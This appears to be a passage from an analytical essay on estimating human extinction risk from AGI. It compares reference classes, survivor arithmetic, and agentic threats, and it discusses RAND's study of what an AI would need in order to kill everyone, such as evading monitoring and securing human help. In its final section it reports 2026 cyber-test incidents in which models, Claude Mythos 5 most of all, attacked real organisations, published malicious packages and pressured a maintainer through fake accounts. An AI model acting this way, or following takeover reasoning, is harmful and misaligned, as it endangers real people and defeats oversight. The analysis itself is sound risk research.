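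An average is the right quantity if AGI is one more threat of the same general kind. Unlike the sum, though, the average depends on how finely someone divides the list. Splitting nuclear war into four possible wars, each with a quarter of the risk, would lower the average and leave the sum unchanged. No way of dividing up threats is obviously correct, though for this list the choice seems to matter less than the bioterrorism estimate.

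### One event or a yearly hazard

Freitas-Groff also has a shorter list of four per-event risks: 0.0011% for a bioterrorist attack, 0.0087% for a biological attack in wartime, 0.4% for an asteroid in an average century, and 0.08% for an asteroid in this century. Their mean is 0.12%, about 23 times the fifty-year figure. At the average annual rate, that much risk would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate.

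Nearly all of this comes from asteroids, which supply 98% of the sum. The asteroid entries don't measure how likely people are to die out after an impact. They compare the number of asteroids over 10 km with the number between 1 and 10 km. Newberry reports Ord's estimates for this century as 1 in 150 million for the larger group and 1 in 120,000 for the smaller one, and dividing one by the other gives exactly 0.08%. (Both are chances per century, so the mix-up between years and centuries doesn't affect the ratio.)

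An "event" in these entries is therefore an impact by an asteroid more than about a kilometre across, and the calculation again assumes that every impact over 10 km, and no smaller one, kills everyone. Counting only impacts over 10 km as events would give 100%, while counting every impact over 100 metres would give far less than 0.4%, because small asteroids are much more common.

The assumed lethality matters just as much. Newberry sees no consensus that even a very large impact would end humanity, but assumes for the calculation that an impact by an object over 10 km wide has at least a 1% chance of doing so. If the chance were exactly 1%, the per-event mean would drop from 0.12% to about 0.004%, slightly below the fifty-year figure.

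Defining the event differently raises the figure. Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply that a disaster at their threshold has about a 0.8% chance of becoming an infinite impact (extinction or permanent collapse), averaged over the seven threats that Freitas-Groff uses. This is too high for extinction alone, but it shows how much the figure depends on how severe a disaster must be to count as an event.

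Freitas-Groff's rule is to lean towards the per-event figure if the danger comes soon after AGI arrives. This is sensible, but it leaves open which event on his list AGI's arrival resembles. For biological weapons, the list counts each attack as an event, but not the weapons' invention, which began the period in which attacks were possible. By analogy, building AGI would begin such a period, and an event would be something like an AI system's attempt to take control by force. The per-event figure would then apply to each attempt, and a forecaster would still need to estimate the number of attempts.

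The arrival of AGI would count as a single event if the first superhuman system would almost certainly either act against humans immediately or never do so. If developers keep releasing more capable systems, and each release brings a new chance of disaster, there would be several events. Ten independent events, each with a 0.12% risk, would give a total risk of about 1.2%.

The annual figure suits a danger that persists, but it partly reflects how often asteroids strike and terrorists attack, and there's no reason to expect AGI to go wrong at that rate. A forecaster who thinks extinction is about equally hard to bring about from any cause would do better to borrow only the lethality of these threats and estimate separately how often AGI would produce a disaster. The per-event list is meant to supply that lethality, but it doesn't do so very well because it has only four entries, two of which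 are about the relative numbers of large and small asteroids.

### Which threats get onto the list

Freitas-Groff uses estimates that are primarily empirical and excludes statements of subjective confidence. He also leaves out supernatural threats and any threat that nobody has analysed empirically. These rules exclude most of Ord's estimates for man-made risks, including 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and about 1 in 10 for AI that isn't aligned with human values, both for existential catastrophe over roughly a century.

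The starting figure has to exclude estimates for AI, because using them to set a prior for AI would be circular. This rules out Pamlin and Armstrong's range of 0–10% over a century, which would also have dominated the total. The middle of that range, 5%, is 500 in a million a year if spread evenly over the century, or about 28 times the sum of all sixteen entries.

Excluding Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is harder to justify, because using it wouldn't be circular. Adding it as a seventeenth entry would raise the mean roughly eighteenfold, to about 20.7 in a million a year, or 0.10% over fifty years. This is a far larger increase than any of the other changes in the table would produce. Ord's figure includes catastrophes with survivors, so the increase for extinction alone would be smaller, though probably still large.

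A good argument for the rule is that a reference class is partly meant to check people's intuitions about new technology against something independent. Ord's worries about engineered pandemics and AI may both come from the same general view of how dangerous powerful technologies are. If his worry about pandemics went into the prior for AI, the check would lose much of its value.

The rule works against the threats most like AGI. A technology that doesn't exist yet has left no craters or casualty records, so the best available estimate of its risk will usually be a judgment. Nine of the sixteen entries are natural hazards, and leaving them out would raise the mean.

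The line between empirical and subjective estimates is also unclear. Pamlin and Armstrong grade the existing estimates for each danger on a scale that runs from no estimates, through experts' best guesses and calculations with large uncertainty, to calculations with small uncertainty. They call the supervolcano estimates "quite rudimentary". For synthetic biology, they found estimates based on possible use in war, which depend on assumptions about how a pathogen would have to differ from existing ones to cause an infinite impact. They report that many experts consider synthetic biology the most serious future risk. Under Freitas-Groff's rule, their figure for synthetic biology, 0.01% over a century, counts, but direct statements of expert concern do not.

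Some threats are left out because no estimate was available, which is not evidence that the risks are small. Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of an ecological catastrophe that crosses their threshold at 0.5% over a century, but found no estimate of the chance that it would become an infinite impact. For a collapse of the global economic and political system, they found no estimate at either level. They say this is because the system is complex and has been so interconnected for only a few years, and because researchers study its economic and geopolitical effects rather than a complete collapse.

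### Is AGI too speculative for this comparison?

The same problem arises with AGI, and it bears on the objection that a speculative danger deserves a lower figure than threats researchers have vetted. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives that objection some support, noting that people mostly describe the risk of extinction from AI in "comparatively vague and *a priori* terms", where *a priori* means based more on reasoning than on observation.

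Closer study sometimes rules out a threat completely. Pamlin and Armstrong recount how the physicist Edward Teller calculated, during the development of the atomic bomb, that a nuclear explosion might set off a chain reaction and ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, had the calculation checked, and the resulting report concluded that Teller was wrong. Lists of extinction threats tend to leave out cases like this because nobody worries about them any more. The average for the remaining threats is therefore too high a starting figure for an alarming argument that no one has yet been able to test.

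The size of this bias depends on how many debunked threats are missing from the list. Each would count as a zero, so adding sixteen would halve the mean, and adding 144 would cut it to a tenth. But the argument for each threat would need to have once seemed about as convincing to well-informed people as the current arguments about AGI, and there probably haven't been that many. The list also already includes a few hazards whose estimated risk fell to almost nothing under scrutiny, such as vacuum collapse. Dividing the mean by two or three therefore seems defensible, but dividing it by a hundred doesn't.

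Any further discount would need evidence that AGI is safe, and a mere lack of evidence that it is dangerous isn't enough. A finding lowers the odds of extinction only if it is less likely in a world where AGI is dangerous than in one where it isn't. Before anyone has built superhuman AGI, neither world would contain a direct demonstration that it is lethal, so the absence of such a demonstration has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the prior. A thorough search for dangerous behaviour that found none would lower the odds, provided the search would probably have succeeded if the danger were real.

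Uncertainty can even push a very low estimate upwards. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue this for biological weapons, where they write that "uncertainty is not cause for reassurance." Suppose someone is 90% confident in a model that puts the annual risk at 1 in a million, and thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is badly wrong and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

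or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times the model's answer. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. This argument has limits, though. It depends on the 10% and on the 1 in 1,000, and somebody has to justify both. It also works in reverse for high estimates, since a person who puts the risk from AGI at 90% has more room to be wrong in one direction than in the other. Being unquantified doesn't make a threat improbable, and it doesn't make it probable either.

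The contrast between vetted and speculative threats is also less sharp than the objection implies. The largest entry on the list is for a disease that nobody has seen. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that untreated rabies kills almost everyone who develops it, and that the 1918 flu reached nearly every community in the world, but no existing disease combines the worst levels of lethality, transmissibility, resistance to treatment and global reach. Even for natural disasters, *Extinction of the human species* suggests only that some past cataclysms "might have wiped out humans" had they happened now. For most entries, researchers have established that the event can happen, but not that it would kill everyone.

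Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that existential risks from nuclear weapons and climate change may have seemed extremely implausible a century ago, and they warn against dismissing the risks from AGI and biotechnology too quickly. A forecaster in 1920 who discounted every speculative danger would have correctly dismissed the fear that the atmosphere would ignite, but would have underestimated the risk of nuclear war.

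The objection affects only one of Freitas-Groff's two reasons for choosing this class. The first reason treats the class as a sample of alarming arguments, so it matters whether anyone has tested them. The second is that the class shows how hard it is to kill every human. This reason depends on whether that would be as hard for AGI as for a pandemic or an asteroid, and the quality of the arguments about AGI doesn't affect it.

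## Why the difficulty of killing everyone matters for every cause

The harder it is to wipe humans out, the less likely any particular cause is to do it. Freitas-Groff gives this as one of his reasons for comparing AGI with asteroids and pandemics. It means that a forecaster may be able to estimate part of the risk from AGI with evidence that has nothing to do with AI. Dividing extinction into stages helps identify that part.

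### Three stages

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three defences that a threat has to get past. People may prevent the catastrophe altogether. If they don't, they may contain it before it becomes global. If that fails too, some of them may live through it and rebuild. The chance that a threat causes extinction in a given period is therefore

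c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the threat causes a catastrophe, and g is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, meaning severe enough to endanger civilisation. The last term, e, which can be called the last-survivor factor, is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that terrorists release an engineered virus this century, a 20% chance that the outbreak then spreads worldwide, and a 1% chance that the resulting pandemic kills everyone. Multiplying the three gives a 0.02% chance of extinction, or 1 in 5,000, and halving any one of them would halve that chance.

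The first two factors vary enormously between threats. A large asteroid does global damage before anyone can respond, so g is close to 1, but such impacts are so rare that c is tiny. Outbreaks of disease are common, and people contain nearly all of them. We have no reason to expect AGI to resemble either threat in these respects. The argument for comparing them is that e might be similar for all threats, because the last survivors would be the same people in every case.

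### How evidence about one cause affects another

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe. If the last-survivor factor is 0.5, the chance of extinction from AI is 10%. If it is 0.05, the chance is 1%. The table adds two other threats, again with invented figures in the second column.

| Cause | Chance of a global catastrophe (c × g) | Extinction if e is 0.5 | Extinction if e is 0.05 |
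| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 20% | 10% | 1% |
| Pandemic | 4% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Asteroid | 0.001% | 0.0005% | 0.00005% |

As long as the causes share this factor, their extinction risks must rise and fall together. Anyone who learns that wiping out the survivors of an asteroid impact would be ten times harder than expected should also cut their estimate of extinction risk from AI tenfold.

In practice, evidence would only change how likely each possible value is. A forecaster might think 0.5 and 0.05 are equally likely. Her average is then 0.275, so she puts the probability of extinction from AI at 20% × 0.275, or 5.5%. She then reads research on how people would cope after a nuclear winter, and judges its findings four times as probable if the true factor is 0.05 as if it is 0.5. Her odds are now four to one in favour of 0.05, so her average falls to 0.14. Her estimate for AI falls to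 2.8%, about half what it was, although she has learned nothing about AI.

This works only because she was uncertain to begin with. If she had been sure that the factor was 0.05, she would have started at 1%, and the research would not have changed her estimate. Someone whose estimate for AI already allows for how hard it is to kill eight billion people would count that difficulty twice if they lowered the estimate again after learning that asteroids are unlikely to kill everyone.

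### Why some people would probably survive

Research on the last-survivor factor is scarce. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* notes that no university has a department that studies such disasters. It suggests that Rodriguez, a researcher who later joined 80,000 Hours, may have spent more time than anyone else studying whether humanity would recover from a collapse.

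In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez (2020) considers three hypothetical catastrophes and assumes that each one causes the world's food, water and power systems and its governments to collapse. She then asks whether everyone would die within about a generation.

| Killed at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgment of extinction |
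| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, severe but temporary cooling | Fairly unlikely |

Food would be the most urgent problem. Rodriguez estimates that existing supplies would keep billions of people alive for only several months to a year, and she expects a great many to starve or die fighting over what was left. But for 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, so spoilage would be the limit. She still expects them to last well over a decade, which would give people time to learn to farm, fish and hunt.

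Rodriguez considers whether survivors would learn the necessary skills fast enough, since some explorers who were fit, trained and well supplied died in places where local people lived comfortably. The Franklin expedition, a party of more than 100, died in the Arctic because its members couldn't hunt as the Inuit did. She replies that between one and two billion people are probably subsistence farmers who already know how to grow food, and that other survivors would have books. She searched a best-selling survival guide for the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions and found almost all of it. Reading about a skill is very different from having it, but only a small fraction of the survivors would need to succeed.

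Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the planet would take only 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes, and says that even a smaller group would not be certain to die out. Today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several genetic diseases, but their population still grew rapidly.

Her main argument is that survivors would be scattered. A drought or an outbreak that killed one group would leave others untouched. Even a nuclear winter after a war between the United States and Russia would be uneven. In the models she cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and 5 to 10°C in the Southern, so farming might still be possible in places such as New Zealand and Australia.

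If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is the chance for one group multiplied by itself once for every group. Suppose 800,000 people live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group does so is

0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99%, it is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups that large, and that 90% is the most she could believe. At 90%, the chance that all 80 die out is about 1 in 5,000.

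The weak point is the assumption that the groups' fates are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something kills all 800 groups together, such as a failure of harvests everywhere, and that otherwise their fates are independent. The chance of extinction is then just over 5%, more than 150 times the original answer, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation gives too low a figure if the groups' fates are linked. She notes that a nuclear winter would affect all of them to some degree, and that people who had lived through the same horrors might all find it hard to trust strangers. She also worries that survivors might end up in one small region, where a single disaster could reach them all.

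Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, which is 99.999% to 99.9999% of people dead. This estimate leaves out damage to the climate and infrastructure, so the true threshold could be reached with more survivors. Her work is a first attempt, with at most ten hours spent on any one question and about an hour on several, including whether natural disasters would kill 800,000 survivors. The broad conclusion that people are hard to eliminate seems fairly secure, since it rests on their numbers and geographic spread, but the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

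### Slow decline and overlapping disasters

Rodriguez deliberately leaves out two ways a collapse could eventually lead to extinction, through a further catastrophe or through centuries of stagnation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues include both in the last-survivor factor because they count extinction whenever it happens, so Rodriguez's judgments cover only part of that factor.

Recovery from a very small population would be slow. A reply to the forum post *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low* quotes a calculation by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book about rebuilding after a collapse. Genetic evidence suggests that the Māori of New Zealand descend from founders who included only about seventy breeding women. If a group of that size grew by 2% a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, it would take eight centuries to reach the population at the time of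 the Industrial Revolution. Dartnell doubts that so few people could keep farming. He thinks they would probably fall back into hunting and gathering and find it very hard to escape.

Over eight hundred years, a small population with a constant 1 in 1,000 annual risk of dying out would have a 55% chance of extinction. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance would be about 8%. Both rates are far above the limit on natural risk that our species' survival record implies, but that record comes from people who had spread over whole continents. A few hundred people in one valley would be much more vulnerable at first, and the danger would fall as they multiplied and spread out.

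Disasters can also combine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of the deadliest accident in aviation history, a collision between two airliners on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had forced planes to divert there, and the airport became so congested that planes had to use the same route for taxiing and take-off. The attack and the congestion would each have been manageable alone. Similarly, a war could leave 100 million people alive but too hungry and disorganised to contain an epidemic that followed.

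Modern economies may make this sort of chain more likely. Rodriguez cites an experiment in which participants ran imaginary companies that supplied power to ten cities. Companies that could move spare power between cities saved money in normal times, but were 35 times more likely to suffer a total failure in all ten. This is mainly a reason to expect a collapse rather than extinction. Once trade and power grids have failed, they no longer connect the survivors, and farmers in remote places depended on them least to begin with.

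Another reply to the same forum post makes a more general objection: if nobody can think of a way something would kill everyone, that is weak evidence that nothing could. Its example is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Some biologists fear these could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, a danger few people had considered until recently. An estimate of the last-survivor factor based only on familiar disasters is therefore probably too low.

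None of these points weakens the link between AGI and other causes of extinction. A slow recovery or a second disaster could wipe out the survivors of a war, a pandemic or an AI catastrophe. If Rodriguez is too optimistic about the centuries after a collapse, the risk of extinction is higher for AGI and for the other causes.

### How much of the factor is shared

A bigger difficulty is that the last-survivor factor can't be exactly the same for every cause, because causes reach people in different ways. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that a nearby gamma-ray burst would strike everywhere on the planet. A disease travels with people, so to kill everyone directly it would have to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and the occupants of shelters. Dust from an asteroid impact could ruin harvests for years without harming anyone directly. A remote island gives good protection from disease,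 some from famine, and none from radiation that covers the whole Earth.

Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates imply that a global catastrophe has about a 1 in 67 chance of leading to extinction or permanent collapse if a supervolcano causes it, but only 1 in 50,000 if a pandemic does. Multiplying these ratios by a 20% chance of a global AI catastrophe gives between a 0.0004% and a 0.3% chance of either outcome. Some of this spread must come from poor estimates, but applying one of these ratios, or their average, to AGI without further argument would still be rash.

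Rodriguez's cases suggest splitting the last-survivor factor into how many people are left after the worst is over and how well that number of people can cope. The number left depends heavily on the cause. How well they cope depends on things that are much the same after any catastrophe, such as stored food, the skills of subsistence farmers and the minimum size of a viable population, though radiation or a ruined climate would make survival harder in some cases. Evidence about asteroids and famines is therefore quite useful for judging the prospects of 80,000 people after an AI catastrophe, but of very little use for judging whether it would leave 80,000 people or none.

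AGI might differ from the other threats mainly in how many survivors it left. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, thinks humanity could withstand most shocks, even ones that killed the vast majority of people, but makes an exception for an AI that set out to kill everyone. Michael Vermeer proposed a RAND Corporation project to examine whether such an AI could succeed. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he explains that the team started from the hypothesis that people are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe out, and tried to disprove it. They concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but they couldn't rule it out. So the obstacles that protect people from asteroids and epidemics seem to give some protection against AI as well, though how much is still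 an open question.

Partial sharing weakens the inference more than one might expect. Suppose the forecaster whose average for the shared factor fell from 0.275 to 0.14 thinks there is only a 50% chance that AI shares this factor, and that otherwise AI has its own factor of 0.8. Reading the research would then lower her average for AI from 0.54 to 0.47, and her estimate of extinction from about 10.8% to 9.4%. The same evidence that halved her estimate when the factor was fully shared now lowers it by only about an eighth, because most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that AI has its own factor.

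### What the argument leaves open

Even if the factor were completely shared, it would not show how likely AGI is to cause a global catastrophe. Two people who agree on a factor of 0.05 but put the chance of a global AI catastrophe at 2% and 80% would estimate the risk of extinction at 0.1% and 4%. The fossil record and studies of famine can't settle that disagreement, because the chance of a catastrophe depends on what AI systems will try to do, what they will be able to do, and whether people can stop them in time. The argument therefore supports applying only the last-survivor factor, or the shared part of it, to AGI, and not Freitas-Groff's average of annual risks.

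The argument also has little bearing on takeover. Scattered communities on islands and mountainsides could keep the species alive without being able to regain control. Freitas-Groff's own results reflect this difference between extinction and takeover. Across all the reference classes he considers, his priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and from 5% to 60% for the share of human resources that AGI would control.

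In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill puts the chance that the human species continues past 2100 at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more, even if AI has disempowered humanity. He argues that keeping some people alive would take a minuscule share of the solar system's resources, so even a slight motive, such as curiosity or an earlier promise, would be enough. Another commenter finds the arguments for extinction after disempowerment quite compelling. If MacAskill is right, the last-survivor factor for AGI could be low even if AGI could easily kill everyone, and evidence from other extinction threats would be a poor guide to it.

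## What changes when the cause is an agent

If a fishing village survives an asteroid impact, the impact won't adapt to reach it. An agent, meaning anything that pursues goals and adapts its actions to reach them, could notice that the village had survived and try something else. As Freitas-Groff puts it, "Killing every single human is difficult by accident", and goal-seeking makes extinction more likely.

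This objection to his comparison mainly concerns the last-survivor factor, the chance that a global catastrophe goes on to kill everyone. To raise it, one only has to doubt that people's numbers and geographic spread protect us as well from an agent as from an accident.

### Why repeated attempts matter

An agent can choose and combine methods so that one covers the gaps left by another. It can also keep going after its first attempt, which may matter most.

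Rodriguez's arithmetic helps to show why. With 80 separate groups that each have an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them do is only about 1 in 5,000. Now suppose that an agent returns to whichever groups are left, and that each attempt has the same 90% chance of eliminating each one. A group has a 10% chance of surviving one attempt, 1% for two and 0.1% for three. The chance that no group survives n attempts is

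(1 − 0.1^n)^80

| Attempts | Chance that a given group survives | Chance that all 80 groups die out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 1% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 99% |

Living in scattered groups protects people very well against a single disaster, which would have to kill every group at once. It protects them much less against an agent that keeps trying to kill the survivors, because a group that escapes one attempt may not escape the next.

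The calculation probably overstates the agent's chance of success, because groups that survive the first attempt are probably the best hidden or the most self-sufficient, so later attempts should work less well. If even one group is permanently out of reach, no number of attempts will cause extinction. Still, an agent doesn't have to be very effective on any one attempt to be far more dangerous than an accident of the same size.

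### Mixing agents and accidents

Many AI catastrophes would not involve an agent of this kind. Terrorists might use an AI system to help design a weapon, or a faulty military system might start a war. Survivors would then face much the same problems as after any other pandemic or war. A forecaster who isn't sure which kind to expect can average over both.

Take an invented 20% chance that AI causes a global catastrophe. If the last-survivor factor is always 0.001, the chance of extinction is 0.02%. Suppose instead that 90% of these catastrophes have that factor, and the other 10% involve an agent that raises it to 0.5. The average factor is then

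0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

and the chance of extinction is 20% of that, or about 1%. This is roughly fifty times the original figure, and 98% of it comes from the catastrophes that involve an agent.

The next table varies the assumptions, keeping the 20% fixed.

| Share involving such an agent | Factor without the agent | Factor with the agent | Chance of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
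| None | 0.001 | – | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.02% |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.5 | 5.0% |
| 10% | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 1.00% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.18% |
| 10% | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.12% |

If 10% of catastrophes involve a determined agent, increasing the factor for ordinary catastrophes a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, only raises the estimated extinction risk from 1.00% to 1.18%. Research on asteroids, famines and nuclear winters can help to estimate that factor. So if the objection is right, the known threats give too low an estimate of the risk, and better evidence about them would hardly improve it. The estimate depends mainly on how often a catastrophe would involve a determined agent and how likely that agent would be to cause extinction.

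Agents may also cause a larger share of the catastrophes that become global than of those that begin, because an agent can work around attempts to contain it. For example, if agents cause 100 of 1,000 AI catastrophes, and people contain half of those but 90% of the other 900, then 50 agent-driven catastrophes and 90 accidents become global. The share caused by agents rises from 10% of all the catastrophes to about 36% of the global ones.

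### What the agent is trying to do

The 0.5 in this example stands for agents with different aims, and some of those agents would have no reason to pursue the last survivors.

An agent that wanted every human dead would have a reason to continue until nobody was left. But few arguments about AGI depend on such a motive. A more common worry is that an AI system would attack people because they could switch it off or compete with it for resources. The risk of being switched off would give it a reason to attack governments, armies and engineers, but that reason would weaken as they did. Farmers with hand tools in a mountain valley couldn't threaten a system that had already defeated every army. Such an agent might kill billions of people and still leave the species alive, especially if it had even a slight reason to keep some of them, as MacAskill suggests it might.

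An agent might have nothing against people but still destroy what they need. Freitas-Groff considers this possibility when he compares AGI to a species that expands into an ecosystem "without regard to neighboring species". Like an asteroid, such an agent wouldn't search for hidden survivors. But the dust from an impact settles after some years, while the damage from an expanding industrial system would last as long as the system kept running, and would probably grow, so stored food would be of limited use. People could live on any land the system didn't need, unless its activities changed the climate or the air everywhere, in which case living somewhere remote wouldn't protect them.

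Splitting the 10% by the agent's aim shows how much the aim matters. Suppose 1 percentage point comes from agents that want everyone dead, with a factor of 0.9, 4 points from agents that only want to remove opposition, with a factor of 0.05, and 5 points from agents that do the damage as a side effect, with a factor of 0.3. The chance of extinction is then about 0.54%, roughly half the earlier figure, and more than half of it comes from side effects. These numbers are also invented, and others would be easy to defend. But an agent doesn't have to hate people, or even aim to kill them, to be a large part of the risk.

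### The comparison already includes agents

Bioterrorism, biological attacks in wartime and nuclear war usually involve people acting on purpose, and they make up 79% of the sum of the sixteen entries on Freitas-Groff's list of known threats. His average therefore already accounts for agency to some extent. Multiplying the whole average by a large factor because AGI is an agent would partly count agency twice.

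The agents on the list have limited aims, however. Terrorists usually want to frighten people, punish them or force a change of policy, and states at war want to win. Very few attackers want to kill everyone, including their own families and followers. One who did would be exposed to the same disease or ruined harvests as the victims, and would probably not live to hunt down survivors. Human attackers also tend to need help, and their helpers may refuse or go to the police.

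The power law behind the bioterrorism estimate comes from attacks under these restraints. It treats an attack that kills billions as a very rare, much larger version of one that kills ten. If an attacker set out to kill billions, past attacks would be a poor guide to the result. An AI agent might be this kind of attacker, since it wouldn't catch diseases or need to eat, although it would need electricity and working hardware.

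Pamlin and Armstrong's estimates allow a rough test of whether agency makes a difference within the known threats. They imply that a disaster at their threshold has a 1 in 50,000 chance of leading to extinction or permanent collapse if it is an ordinary pandemic, but 1 in 100 if it comes from synthetic biology. The hazards are similar, but human design seems to make the worst outcome 500 times more likely. Some of that difference must come from poor estimates, and the synthetic biology figure may include accidents in which no one intended harm. The comparison also measures the effect of deliberately designing a disease, not the effect of an attacker who keeps going.

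Nuclear war doesn't fit the pattern, because its implied chance is only 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 77 for a major asteroid impact. The people who fight a nuclear war act deliberately, but they aren't trying to kill the last villagers in Patagonia. So the mere presence of an agent is a bad guide to the last-survivor factor. It matters more whether the agent's goals would lead it to keep harming people after it had beaten its main opponents.

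Freitas-Groff also uses agency to explain why researchers think man-made risks are much greater than natural ones. A simpler explanation for much of that gap is that our survival record limits how high the natural risks could be, but not the new ones. He lists climate change and nuclear war at the same annual risk, 0.5 in a million, even though climate change is not intended to hurt anyone. The gap is therefore weak evidence about how much agency adds to a risk.

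Agency can even make a hazard less dangerous. Nuclear powers try to deter each other by threatening to retaliate, which would not work on an asteroid. An AI system that still depended on people, or that had something to lose, might also respond to threats and offers. These would be most useful before a catastrophe, because a few thousand survivors would have little to bargain with.

### Whether an AI could finish the job

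*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer's team at RAND, sets aside whether an AI would ever want to kill everyone and examines whether it could succeed if it tried. It considers how an AI might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Vermeer's team at RAND concluded that nuclear war would most likely leave survivors even if an AI controlled every warhead in the world. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction either, but the team thought that a much more extreme, deliberate alteration of the climate could. They also considered engineered pandemics a plausible cause, though some communities would isolate themselves, which was the main obstacle. Vermeer describes every route to extinction as immensely challenging and says that none could happen by accident. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames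 to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team also recognised that a capable adversary might combine several methods.

The team identified four things that an AI would need, and concluded that it would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing for long enough.
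- It would have to keep operating after people could no longer support it.

Vermeer explains that the collapse of society wouldn't be enough to kill everyone, so the AI would need to keep operating and take further action. This fits the arithmetic of repeated attempts. It also suggests a temporary safeguard. As long as people maintain the power stations and build the computer chips, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working, so a sensible agent would wait. The safeguard would disappear once machines could do this work.

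A list of four requirements can make extinction look less likely than it is. If each had an independent 30% chance of being met, the chance of all four would be 0.8%. But controlling physical systems, persuading people and operating alone all depend on general competence, so a system that could do one could probably do the others. If those three always came together and the fourth stayed independent, the chance of all four would be 30% × 30%, or 9%. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI that met all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

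It would also be a mistake to read "immensely challenging" as a low last-survivor factor and use that in the mixture instead of 0.5. An agent that had deliberately caused a global catastrophe would probably have already gained control of important systems and got past human defences, so it would have overcome several of RAND's obstacles. Only the remaining obstacles, such as isolated communities and the need to run without human help, are relevant to the 0.5. RAND's work gives good reasons to think that these obstacles are serious, but does not quantify them.

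RAND's scenarios mostly assume a world that people still govern, where an AI has to evade monitoring and act before anyone stops it. After a takeover, it might have decades to act, with nobody able to interfere. Secrecy and speed would matter much less, and extinction would depend mostly on whether the agent had any reason to continue.

The requirement of an objective also means the team did not really test an agent that destroys what people need while pursuing something else. That would be neither an attempt at extinction nor quite an accident. A factory's owners don't poison a river to kill the fish, but the pollution continues for as long as the factory runs.

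### Tasks pursued at other people's expense

Cybersecurity tests provide some evidence about a far milder version of this behaviour. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into the systems of real organisations. In the tests, the models had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet.

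Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. When one approach failed, the model tried others, and it eventually published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they weren't. Researchers re-ran the model from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real. It became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

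Other Claude models were easier to stop. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, though it continued in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, found similar behaviour in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* says the tests were run "under deliberately permissive conditions", with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software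 project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model had simply been confused about who was real. They replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to suggest that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four such edits, the model said more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample when it resumed the task, even after sixteen edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it held back in 22 of 25 samples.

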